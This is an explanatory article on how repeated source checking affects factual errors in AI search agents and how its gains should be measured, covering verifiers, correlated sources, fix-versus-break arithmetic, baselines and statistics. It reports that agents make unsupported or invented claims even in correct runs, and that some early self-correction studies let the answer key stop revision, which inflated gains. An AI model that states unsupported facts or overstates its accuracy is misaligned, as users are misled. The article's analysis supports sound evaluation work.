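# Repeated source checking in AI search agents: its effect on factual errors and how that effect is measured

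## How search agents check their answers

A search agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that queries a search engine or document collection, reads the results and answers a question. Search agents get facts wrong, sometimes even after retrieving the right page. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to catch these errors by having the agent or a second program compare the answer with sources before the user sees it, then accept, revise or replace it. One such cycle is a verification round, and many recent systems run several.

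### The loop and two ways it fails

Older systems searched once, using the user's own question, and gave the model the top documents. If the search returned the wrong documents, the model could not request others. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single search with a loop that most search agents still use. The model writes a short thought about what it needs, takes an action, reads the result and writes the next thought. In the paper's question-answering tests, the model could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

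Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) formalize the loop in *SoK*, a survey of such systems. At step t, the agent has a memory Mₜ, which starts as the question. The model uses this memory to choose an action: retrieve, reason, use another tool, or STOP. If it retrieves, the agent adds the new text oₜ to its memory, so that Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {oₜ}. It adds the model's intermediate conclusions in the same way. At STOP, the model writes its answer from the memory. The model therefore judges for itself whether it has read enough, and it can mistake its early guesses for evidence because they are stored with the pages it found.

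*BrowseComp-Plus*, by Chen, Ma and colleagues, reproduces a question that asks for a publication from before June 2023 about cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication must have three co-authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is a paper on the science of bread making.

An agent searching for papers on food, science and tradition might find a 2022 article on fermented foods with three authors. The topic and date fit, and a university page confirms that one author has a PhD. If the agent stops there and names the article, it gives a premature answer, which is an answer given before the agent has found evidence for every part of the question. In this case, it still lacks evidence for the post in West Bengal that the question mentions. If the agent also says that the second author taught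 at a college in Kolkata, and cites the article's abstract, which lists no affiliations, it makes an unsupported claim. An unsupported claim is a statement that the cited or retrieved sources do not support, even if it happens to be true.

A run that ends in a correct answer can also contain unsupported claims, and scoring only the final answer won't reveal them. Yao and colleagues read the full records of 50 runs that ended in correct answers and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of them, compared with 14% for runs without search.

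The West Bengal question comes from BrowseComp (2025), a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to grade. Agents search the live web for the answers, so the difficulty of the set shifts as pages appear, change and disappear.

BrowseComp-Plus uses 830 questions from BrowseComp and replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, in which human annotators confirmed the evidence for each clue. Since every agent searches the same documents, researchers can test the effect of changing one part of an agent at a time. Chen and colleagues raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1% by changing only the search tool.

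*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests assistants more broadly. Its 466 questions span three levels of difficulty. Each has one short answer, and finding it may require files, images or calculation as well as the web. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) has since listed an agent at 64.8% on the 165 public questions.

### Forms of checking

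Rereading is the check that takes the least compute. The model is told to look for mistakes in its own draft without searching again. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) turned this into a procedure in which the model drafts an answer, plans questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them and then revises.

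When Llama 65B checked a draft by answering its own test questions, its final answers were more accurate if the draft was not in the prompt. On list questions, such as which politicians were born in Boston, 17% of the names it gave were correct without the check. This rose to 29% when the model answered the test questions with the draft in the prompt, and to 36% when it planned and answered them in separate prompts, with the draft left out of the second. A model tends to repeat an earlier error that is in its prompt. A good part of the improvement came from giving fewer names, as wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 per question and correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

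An agent can also check its answer by searching again, which takes more resources. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), published a few months before Chain-of-Verification, uses this method. The model writes a first answer, sends queries about it to Google, reads an extract of up to 400 characters from the top page, writes a critique and corrects the answer. It does this for at most three rounds and stops early if the answer stays the same for two corrections in a row. For answers several paragraphs long, this kind of checker can split the text into separate claims and search for each.

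A separate verifier can also check the answer. This is a model or program that receives the question and a candidate answer (one the agent has proposed but not yet accepted as final) and returns a verdict, usually after running its own searches. The verifier may be a different model, or the same model with a fresh prompt and no memory of the first run. It can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The check has no effect if the verifier accepts every answer, and an overly strict verifier leads the agent to abandon correct answers.

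Some systems generate several candidate answers before checking them. The agent runs the same question N times, and the system selects the most frequent answer (majority vote) or the one with the highest score or stated confidence (best-of-N). Neither method can return a correct answer if all N candidates are wrong.

Feedback avoids that limit. The verifier identifies what is missing, such as evidence placing any of the authors in West Bengal, and the agent uses this to search again. The agent can then reach an answer that none of its earlier runs contained, but it can also abandon a correct one.

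### Why a check needs new evidence

In the fermented-food example, rereading the memory could show that no page mentions West Bengal, but it could not settle whether the author taught there. If the model fills that gap from the same recollection that produced the draft, the check has no independent evidence to compare the draft against.

Gou and colleagues ran their correction loop with and without the search tool. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's first answers scored 64.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 100. Correction rounds without search raised the score to 67.3, while rounds with search raised it to 74.9. For the older model text-davinci-003, the corresponding scores were 58.6, 58.3 and 64.9, so only the rounds with search improved its score.

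The first answers in this comparison came from a model that had not searched, so the gain mixes the benefit of checking with the benefit of having any sources. The same experiments included a fairer comparison, in which the first answer came from a ReAct-style agent that had already searched. ChatGPT still improved on the ambiguous questions, from 64.8 to 72.2, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two pages, it went from 50.2 to 50.0. These early results are mixed on whether a second search helps an agent that has already searched.

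Models built to reason at length also recheck their own work constantly, without consulting sources. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often these rechecks change anything. They collected solutions to maths problems from four models and had GPT-5 label the steps. Steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the solution. For Qwen3-8B, the model they report in most detail, 40–58% of those reflections were rechecks of an earlier result, and roughly 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed it.

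That number is easy to overinterpret because a recheck counts as confirmatory whenever it uncovers no error, whether the step was correct or the check missed a mistake. The share also depends on the sample. In a pool of 10,000 rechecks that the same team assembled from older competition problems, about 30% were corrective. When the researchers suppressed every recheck they could detect, solutions became 11–13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three models. When they instead suppressed only rechecks whose nearest matches in the pool had mostly been redundant, average accuracy stayed within a point of the original, slightly above it for two models and slightly below for the third.

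In maths, most rechecks change nothing, but the few that do are worthwhile. It is unclear how far this applies to search agents. Maths is easier to check by rereading than a fact such as where an author taught, because the model can redo a calculation from what is already on the page.

### Sources and models that share their errors

A second page adds evidence only if it does not simply repeat the first. Suppose two sources are each right about a yes-or-no claim 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both are wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They therefore agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 0.81/0.82 = 98.8% of the time. If the second source is instead a copy of the first, the two always agree but are still right only 90% of the time, so an agent that finds the copy gains no new evidence.

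Real sources are often in between, like two reporters who attended the same press conference. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much evidence such reports provide in a simple model where each report is right 65% of the time. The table shows their results for three agreeing reports from one source. The last column converts these results into probabilities that the claim is true, assuming it was initially as likely to be true as false.

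| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth this many independent reports | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Even modest correlation between errors removes most of the benefit of repeated checking. The obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but this can make its estimates worse. When reports from one source erred independently, the instruction moved Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol further from the correct probability, because they followed it and discarded useful evidence.

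Copies are common in the material that agents search. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They consider this a lower bound because the sample held only about 28% of the full archive. They also showed language models false claims about invented people. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when it saw one report and 71% when it saw three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reprints came from one wire story barely changed either model's acceptance rate.

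The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when it had that note, but without a note it accepted every false claim that came in three different wordings. An agent that checks a claim against three pages may also see three wordings of the same false claim, and search engines do not supply such notes. Simple detection also fails on reworded text. The team's text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had rewritten.

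The arithmetic for copied sources also applies to a model that checks its own work. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and its check repeats all of its mistakes. An answer it approves is still only 90% likely to be right. Real models repeat some of their mistakes when checking, but not all. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. At those odds, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' errors would accept 37% to 68% of its own.

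Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a broader study without search that compared 37 models on nine benchmarks, mostly in maths, logic and general knowledge. Checking helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the verifier came from a different model family. The benefit was smaller when the two models gave more similar answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

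Shared error may only partly explain why self-checking brings a small gain. Lu and colleagues found signs of self-checking in 96% of the solutions from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3, so a further self-check may add little because the model has already done one. This would not explain why strong models accept more of the mistakes made by models in their own family.

A search agent and its verifier can make the same error because they share a model family, sources, or both. Even a verifier from another family will read the same misleading page if it sends the same query to the same search engine. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a common model family, document collection or tool among the reasons why agreement among several agents may provide much less information than agreement among the same number of independent agents. According to the paper,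 the most dangerous error from an outside source is the particular wrong answer that the model already rates as plausible.

### What goes wrong in failed searches

How much a check can catch depends on which mistakes agents make. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed trajectories from eight openly available models on five benchmarks, including BrowseComp. For each trajectory, an annotator marked the earliest decision that established the failure and assigned it a single cause.

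| Category | What the agent did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Mismanagement | Compared, dropped or updated its candidate answers badly, for example by settling early on a partial match | 27.2% |
| Search Coverage Gap | Never looked for a decisive piece of evidence | 22.8% |
| Constraint Neglect | Accepted a candidate despite a visible conflict with the question | 19.1% |
| Unverified Source Reliance | Trusted a snippet, title or weak source without checking the original | 16.5% |
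| Entity-Relation Misbinding | Attached a fact to the wrong person, work, date or role | 11.3% |
| Unsupported Answer | Gave an answer without evidence, where no other category explains the failure | 3.0% |

The table has no separate row for premature answers. The fermented-food run would probably count as Candidate Mismanagement, since the agent settled on an article that matched some of the clues, but an agent that stops before looking in an obvious place falls under Search Coverage Gap. The 3% figure doesn't mean that unsupported claims are rare, because annotators used that label only after ruling out the other five, and they labelled one cause per wrong answer rather than every unsupported statement.

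The shares are approximate for two other reasons. One person labelled each case, with suggestions from a language model. The team also discarded runs in which the search tool failed to return the decisive evidence, so the table leaves out some of the failures agents had least control over.

Still, more than three quarters of these failures had a primary cause other than a gap in the search. In a quarter of all failures, the text the agent had retrieved contained the correct answer word for word. Agents that searched more had fewer coverage gaps, but a larger share of their failures came from mishandling candidates and ignoring conflicts. They also rarely noticed their mistakes, and made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error.

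Liang and colleagues then tested whether diagnosing the error in a failed run could help fix it. GPT-5.5 read the trajectory, located the error and wrote repair instructions, and the agent resumed from that point. The model Kimi-K2.6 had originally answered 34.0% of 335 questions about recent facts correctly. The repairs fixed 37 of the 213 failed runs that had ended in an answer, raising accuracy to 45.1%. Restarting those runs from scratch fixed 20 and raised accuracy to 40.0%. Telling the agent only to reconsider, at the same point where the repair instructions had been given, fixed 12. A resumed run keeps the reasoning that led to the error, and a vague warning was evidently not enough to overcome it.

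A plain second attempt therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement. The rest came with help from another model and took about five GPT-5.5 calls per diagnosis. Every run the auditor examined was also known in advance to have failed, so the auditor did not have to identify wrong answers, which is the hardest part of a verifier's job. A verifier in ordinary use does have to identify them, and each false rejection can lead the agent to abandon a correct answer.

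## How a gain over a single pass is calculated

The gain over a single-pass baseline is the share of answers that checking changes from wrong to right, minus the share it changes from right to wrong. In the baseline, the same agent answers once with no separate checking step.

### Fixes minus breaks

Suppose the single pass answers a share A of the questions correctly. Four rates then describe one verification round:

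- r is the chance that the verifier rejects a wrong answer.
- f is the chance that the agent replaces a rejected wrong answer with a right one.
- w is the chance that the verifier rejects a right answer.
- b is the chance that the agent replaces a rejected right answer with a wrong one.

Wrong answers make up 1 − A of the total, and a fraction rf of them become right. Right answers make up A, and a fraction wb of them become wrong. So

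gain = (1 − A)rf − Awb

In this example, an agent answers 400 questions and gets half of them right (A = 0.5). The verifier rejects 140 of the 200 wrong answers (r = 0.7), and the agent fixes 35 of those (f = 0.25). The verifier also rejects 40 of the 200 right answers (w = 0.2), and the agent breaks 12 of those (b = 0.3). The 35 fixes minus the 12 breaks give a gain of 23 questions, which raises the score from 50% to 55.75%.

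This verifier catches most errors, and 78% of the answers it rejects are wrong. The gain is still under 6 points, mainly because the agent fixes few of the errors that the verifier catches. Even a verifier that caught every error would raise the gain only to 9.5 points.

The same four rates produce a loss if the agent starts at 80%. The verifier then receives 320 right answers and 80 wrong ones. It rejects 64 of the right answers and 56 of the wrong ones, so most of its rejections are now mistaken. The agent corrects 14 of the wrong answers but replaces about 19 of the right ones with wrong ones, and the score falls by 1.3 percentage points. With these rates, one round of checking raises the score only if the agent starts below 74.5%.

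Results from *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, fit this pattern. Five models reviewed their own answers without outside help, which lowered accuracy by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The reviews worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In about 70% of the worsened cases, the model had found a fault in a correct answer. By the same formula, a gain measured only on questions that an agent usually fails will not carry over to a full benchmark, because the agent starts with very few correct answers that a review could make wrong.

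Published fix rates are shares of either all answers or only the wrong ones. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) uses all answers, but the formula needs the share of wrong answers. For an agent that answers 80% of questions correctly, fixing 5% of all answers means fixing a quarter of its errors.

### Several rounds

The gain from a second round depends on what the system does with accepted answers. If acceptance is final, 220 of the 400 answers in the example leave the loop after the first check, 160 right and 60 wrong. The other 180 go back to the agent and then to the verifier again.

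Let p be the chance that an answer that is right now ends up right when the loop finishes, and q the same chance for an answer that is wrong now. A right answer either passes at once or goes back to the agent, which keeps it right with chance 1 − b. A wrong answer can end up right only if the verifier rejects it. If the four rates stay constant,

p = (1 − w) + w[(1 − b)p + bq]

q = r[fp + (1 − f)q]

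The example's rates give p = 0.955 and q = 0.352. Half the answers start right and half start wrong, so accuracy approaches 0.5 × 0.955 + 0.5 × 0.352 = 65.3%. Much of the remaining error comes from false acceptances. The first round passed 60 wrong answers, or 15% of the questions, and later rounds cannot correct them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out the other case, in which the model reconsiders every answer in every round, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. In the notation used here, accuracy approaches rf/(rf + wb), whatever the starting accuracy. In the example, this limit is 74.5%, which is also the starting accuracy at which a single round stops helping.

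The table gives the example's accuracy under both rules. The last column keeps acceptance final but halves the fix rate f after each round.

| Rounds | Acceptance final, constant rates | Every answer rechecked, constant rates | Acceptance final, f halves each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.1% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 63.5% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 64.4% | 68.1% | 58.2% |
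| 10 | 65.3% | 72.8% | 58.2% |
| Limit | 65.3% | 74.5% | 58.2% |

The last column is probably the most realistic for search agents. In the search agent studied in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), fixes fell off quickly while breaks continued at a lower rate. Yang and colleagues found that constant rates predicted accuracy well over five rounds, but they asked models the same question again without search.

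The fix rate can fall from round to round even if the agent gets no worse at fixing errors, because the easy errors tend to be fixed first. Suppose half the wrong answers are easy, with a 45% chance of being fixed in each round, and half are hard, with a 5% chance. The average fix rate is 25% in the first round. By the second round, hard errors outnumber easy ones and the average falls to 20%, then to 15% in the third round and 12% in the fourth. The number of correct answers the agent breaks may not fall with the fix rate, because each newly fixed answer that returns to the verifier is another answer the agent can break.

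*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and suggests that this is because strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors. In *MatSciBench*, when a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had repeated the same answer 56% of the time. On the reasoning puzzles of *KOR-Bench* (2024), models made most of their corrections in the first two of five rounds.

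### Gains that depended on the answer key

In some early reports of self-correction, revision could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The 2023 methods RCI and Reflexion had language models review and revise their own answers, but the test program compared each answer with the answer key and ended the loop as soon as the model was right.

This sets w to 0 and r to 1. In the running example, the gain from one round rises from 5.75 to 12.5 points, even though the agent is no better at judging or fixing its answers. After ten rounds its accuracy would be 97%. On a multiple-choice test, a program that picked untried options at random would eventually score 100%.

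In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of loop with the answer key and then without it. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Answer key stops the loop | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
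|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Without the answer key, every gain turned into a loss. Accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell sharply because GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones. The wrong options on that test often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may have pushed it towards one of them.

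Later results are more favourable to self-correction. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models without search or an answer key, and the pooled results improved on every benchmark. The largest and steadiest gains came on logic problems where a model can test a proposed solution against each stated condition. On these problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 17.9% of all answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, the same model changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong.

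Like the logic problems, a BrowseComp question lists conditions that the answer must meet. But the two are similar only after the agent has found pages that show whether an answer meets each condition. None of these experiments involved search, so they cannot show how often that happens.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, isolated the effect of verifier quality by giving two checkers the same candidate answers and the same prompt. Small models answered each maths problem four times. When the answers disagreed, a checker examined each distinct one, and a fixed rule either chose a candidate or kept the majority answer. For each checker, the table counts the wrong majority answers that were corrected (fixes) and the correct ones that were replaced with wrong ones (breaks).

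| Problems | Small model checks its own answers | gpt-oss-120b checks them |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18 fixed, 57 broken | 61 fixed, 2 broken |
| MATH-500 | 28 fixed, 50 broken | 59 fixed, 1 broken |
| JEEBench | 33 fixed, 50 broken | 28 fixed, 1 broken |

On GSM8K, the small models approved right answers only 1.6 times as often as wrong ones, compared with 47.5 times for gpt-oss-120b. A majority is itself evidence that an answer is right, and Agrawal and colleagues estimated that a checker needs a ratio above 32 before its approval of a lone dissenting answer should outweigh three matching votes. The small models' ratio was too low for any decision rule to justify overturning any majority.

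### What a fair baseline needs

A checked run uses more compute than a single pass, and extra compute can raise a score even without checking. A matched-compute comparison therefore allows the baseline as much computing or searching as the checking method uses.

The choice of baseline can reverse a result. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, the method scored 83.0% on GSM8K, which was 6.3 points above a single answer (76.7%) but 5.2 points below a majority vote over nine independent answers (88.2%).

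Responses can differ greatly in length, so tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are usually a better measure of resource use than the number of responses. Researchers still have to choose which tokens to count. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), the verifier wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per maths problem and read 71,628, while a single attempt at the problem wrote 5,284 and read 795. The verifier therefore used as many tokens as about 8 attempts if only written tokens are counted, or about 19 if read tokens are included. The choice should matter at least as much for search agents, which read many long pages and write comparatively little. Token counts also leave out search fees and page requests.

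Checking can still outperform a baseline that gets more than one attempt. *Argus* (2026) describes a search agent in which a model called the Navigator checks the evidence and sends out further searches. Starting from a single searcher, this loop beat a majority vote over eight independent runs by 6.0, 8.0 and 11.6 points, depending on which of three searchers it used. That is much stronger evidence than a win over one run, although eight runs may not use the same amount of compute as one run plus its follow-up searches. The Navigator was also trained for its role, whereas a majority vote requires no training.

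The baseline also needs the same tools and models as the checked run. In CRITIC's first comparison, only the checking step could search. Extra searches also give the checked run more chances to find a leaked copy of the benchmark's answers. If the verifier is a stronger model, another baseline is that model answering the questions alone. Agrawal and colleagues did not run this baseline, and they acknowledge that it could weaken the practical case for their method. They also did not test a vote over eight answers, which would have been a fair comparison because their checker added 44% to 100% to the tokens spent on the original four. They estimated from the small benefit of the fourth answer that four more would not close the gap.

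The wording of the first prompt also affects the measured gain. An earlier study asked a model to write text using a list of 20 to 30 concepts, and reported that self-correction raised coverage from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt had not clearly required the model to use every concept, while the feedback identified the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts without correction. Adding the correction step lowered coverage to 75.1%.

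Finally, the single-pass agent and the agent that rechecks sources need the same number of attempts at each question. Pass@1 is the share of questions an agent answers correctly in one run, and pass@k is the share it answers correctly in at least one of k runs. Identifying the correct run requires the answer key, so pass@k measures how often a perfect verifier could select a correct answer, not how often a user would receive one.

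*PrimeSeeker* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its search agent had a pass@1 of 76% and a "budgeted solve rate" of 91% on one set of questions, and 41% and 68% on a harder set. For the solve rate, the agent could retry up to five times within 300 tool calls, and the test stopped at the first answer that matched the reference. The paper states this rule openly and uses the solve rate to compare how efficiently agents search. Treating the 15- and 27-point differences as the effect of checking would repeat the mistake of 2023. The agent's pass@3, from three independent runs, was 90% and 64% on the two sets, so repeated attempts alone could explain most of the differences.

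### Sampling error

A benchmark is a sample of the questions an agent might face. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of a score s on n independent questions, √(s(1 − s)/n). A score of 40% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 30% to 50%. For the same score, the interval would extend 7.5 points either way on the 165 public GAIA questions and 3.3 points on the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

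Comparing two methods on the same questions can be more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because questions that both get right or both get wrong give no evidence about which is better. Suppose checking corrects 20 of 200 answers but makes 9 correct answers wrong, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of 200 questions and were near 50%, the margin of error on their difference would be almost 10 points. Pairing the answers by question reduces it to about 5 points.

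McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as the standard test for such paired results, uses only the 29 answers that changed. If checking had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 9 would occur with probability p = 0.06. That is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so a gain of 5.5 points on 200 questions is at most weak evidence that checking helps. With 400 questions and the same proportions, p would be about 0.006.

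When a result is this close to the threshold, the version of the test can determine which side it falls on. The simplest approximation compares (20 − 9)²/(20 + 9) with a standard distribution and gives p = 0.04. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, uses the exact coin-toss calculation for fewer than 25 changes and a corrected approximation for 25 or more. For the 29 changes here, the corrected approximation again gives 0.06. An author who tried several versions could report whichever one gave a p-value below the threshold.

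Agents' scores also vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of twelve set-ups. Within a set-up, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the models set to choose the most likely output at every step. A gain of 2 or 3 points between one run with checking and a separate run without it may therefore be due to chance. Comparing the answers before and after the check within the same run removes part of this noise, because both scores share the same first attempt.

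Repeated runs make a score more precise, but they add no new questions, so treating three runs of 100 questions as 300 questions makes the confidence interval too narrow. Miller recommends first averaging the runs for each question. In an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions, answering each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

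A method meant to use fewer searches without losing accuracy needs a different test, because a small study can easily miss a loss. In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) tested a rule for stopping a search agent and required the data to rule out an accuracy loss of more than 2 points. In one test on 1,000 questions, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, but the interval extended to a loss of 2.6 points, so they recorded that the rule had failed the test.

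### Abstentions, grading and the choice of round

An agent may also abstain, explicitly declining to answer, or run out of budget before it answers. Suppose that out of 100 questions an agent gets 50 right and 30 wrong, abstains on 15 and leaves 5 unfinished. Its score is 50% over all questions and 62.5% over those it answered. If a verifier then withdraws 10 of the wrong answers and 2 of the right ones, and the agent abstains on those questions, the score over all questions falls to 48%, while the score over answered questions rises to 70.6%.

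Both figures are useful. A user who would act on a wrong answer may well prefer the second system, even though it answers fewer questions correctly. Reporting only one figure is a mistake, and so is comparing one method's share of answered questions with another's share of all questions.

Whether unfinished runs are counted can change a score even more. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave a search agent a passage that settled the question. In 19 of 51 runs, the agent used up its search budget without returning an answer. They kept those runs in the total. Dropping them would have multiplied the agent's score by 1.6.

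Language models often grade the answers too, because agents can phrase a correct answer in many ways. Suppose a grader passes a wrong answer with probability u and fails a right one with probability v. If those rates are the same before and after checking, the measured gain is the true gain times 1 − u − v. If both rates are 5%, the 5.75-point gain in the running example would be measured as 5.2 points.

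The larger danger is that checking changes the grader's error rates, because a revised answer may be longer, more confident or have more citations. If half the answers are wrong and the grader starts passing 8% of the wrong ones instead of 2%, the score rises by 3 points even though no more answers are correct. Using the same model as verifier and grader adds another risk, since it will tend to miss the same errors in both roles. Pagadala and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as their main grader in tests without search, but had a model from another family grade gpt-oss-120b's own answers. They also had that second model regrade a random 20% of the other answers, and compared the grades with the results of simple text matching.

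Answer keys also contain errors. Agrawal and colleagues excluded 6 of their 198 original GSM8K problems (3%) because the published answer was wrong or the question did not determine an answer. Many of the gains that papers report are about the same size.

A loop with ten rounds produces ten scores, and the highest usually overstates what a user can expect. If ten scores had the same true value and varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest would exceed that value by 2.3 points on average. Successive rounds share many answers, so the overstatement is smaller in practice, but some remains. For one benchmark, Wan and colleagues report a gain of 6 points at the best round and 3 points after the tenth.

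*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about the same problem when researchers pick the best of several runs after seeing the results. It can also arise when the methods compared have equal budgets. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) found that verification matched or beat voting at every token budget tested. However, each method's result at a given budget comes from its best setting, and verification had two settings to vary while voting had one.

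Researchers should choose the number of rounds, and any other setting, on questions separate from those used to measure the gain. Agrawal and colleagues chose their checker and decision rule on the first 60 pairs of GSM8K problems. They decided in advance that the method had to beat majority vote by at least 3 points on the rest. They ran that test once, and the method scored 94.1%, against 88.8% for majority vote.

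## More searching against more checking on BrowseComp

A search agent with tool calls left can use them to look for other answers or to check the ones it has. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) compared these two uses on 100 randomly chosen BrowseComp questions. They tested three openly available models, GLM-4.5, K2 and Qwen3-2507, each in a ReAct-style loop with one search tool. The conference version (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) added two more samples of questions and a second measure of cost.

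### Making an agent continue

Raising the limit on tool calls did little, because the agents often stopped before reaching it. With a limit of 50 calls instead of 15, Qwen3-2507 made only slightly more calls, and its accuracy fell.

The researchers therefore waited until the agent had answered, then offered it more searches and encouraged it to try other approaches. This technique is known as budget forcing. In one example, the question describes a 1990s cartoon in which a soap-opera actor voiced a character with several heads. The agent answered *Animaniacs*. After the offer of more searches, it went back to looking for cartoons with such a character.

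One such message, offering up to 50 more calls, more than doubled GLM-4.5's calls and raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%. Qwen3-2507 received 15 more calls at a time, and its accuracy rose from 8% to 18%. K2's accuracy rose from 11% to 14%. GLM-4.5 and K2 did best after the first message and Qwen3-2507 after the fifth. Further messages eventually lowered the agents' accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that models struggle to reason coherently over very long trajectories. Another possible reason is that each message can lead the model to abandon right answers as well as fix wrong ones. The model gets the message whether its answer is right or wrong, as if a verifier had rejected every answer. At 19% accuracy, it has only 19 right answers in every 100 to lose. If GLM-4.5 abandoned a quarter of those, it had to fix about 16% of the wrong ones to reach 27%. At the next message, it has 27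 right answers to lose, and it has already fixed many of the easy errors. If it again abandons a quarter of its right answers, accuracy falls unless it fixes at least about 9% of the wrong ones.

The paper does not report fixes and breaks separately, so the results fit either explanation. A rule like HALT's, which continues only when the evidence doesn't cover the whole question, should put fewer right answers at risk.

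These gains are also approximate. GLM-4.5 scored 19% in this experiment and 16% in the next, with the same questions and 50-call limit. The 18% for Qwen3-2507 is the best score from seven successive extensions.

### Finding an answer and picking it

The researchers also ran the agents up to 32 times on each question, starting over each time. At least one of GLM-4.5's 32 runs found the correct answer on 67% of the questions, but the majority vote was correct on only 41%. For K2 the two figures were 43% and 15%, and for Qwen3-2507 they were 74% and 22%.

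Voting across runs fails when an agent gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. If 3 of 32 runs are right and 4 give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins. Qwen3-2507 found the right answer at least once on more questions than GLM-4.5 did, but voting picked the right answer about half as often for Qwen3-2507 as for GLM-4.5. More runs would help Qwen3-2507 little without a better way to choose among its answers.

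### How the verifier scores an answer

To choose better, the researchers turned each search agent into a verifier. The model, the loop and the search tool stayed the same, and only the prompt changed. The new prompt tells the model to check a proposed answer without trying to answer the question itself. It first lists every condition that the question sets, then searches for evidence on each one. A condition counts as met only if the search results explicitly support it. The confidence score is

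c = (number of conditions that the search results confirm) / (number of conditions in the question)

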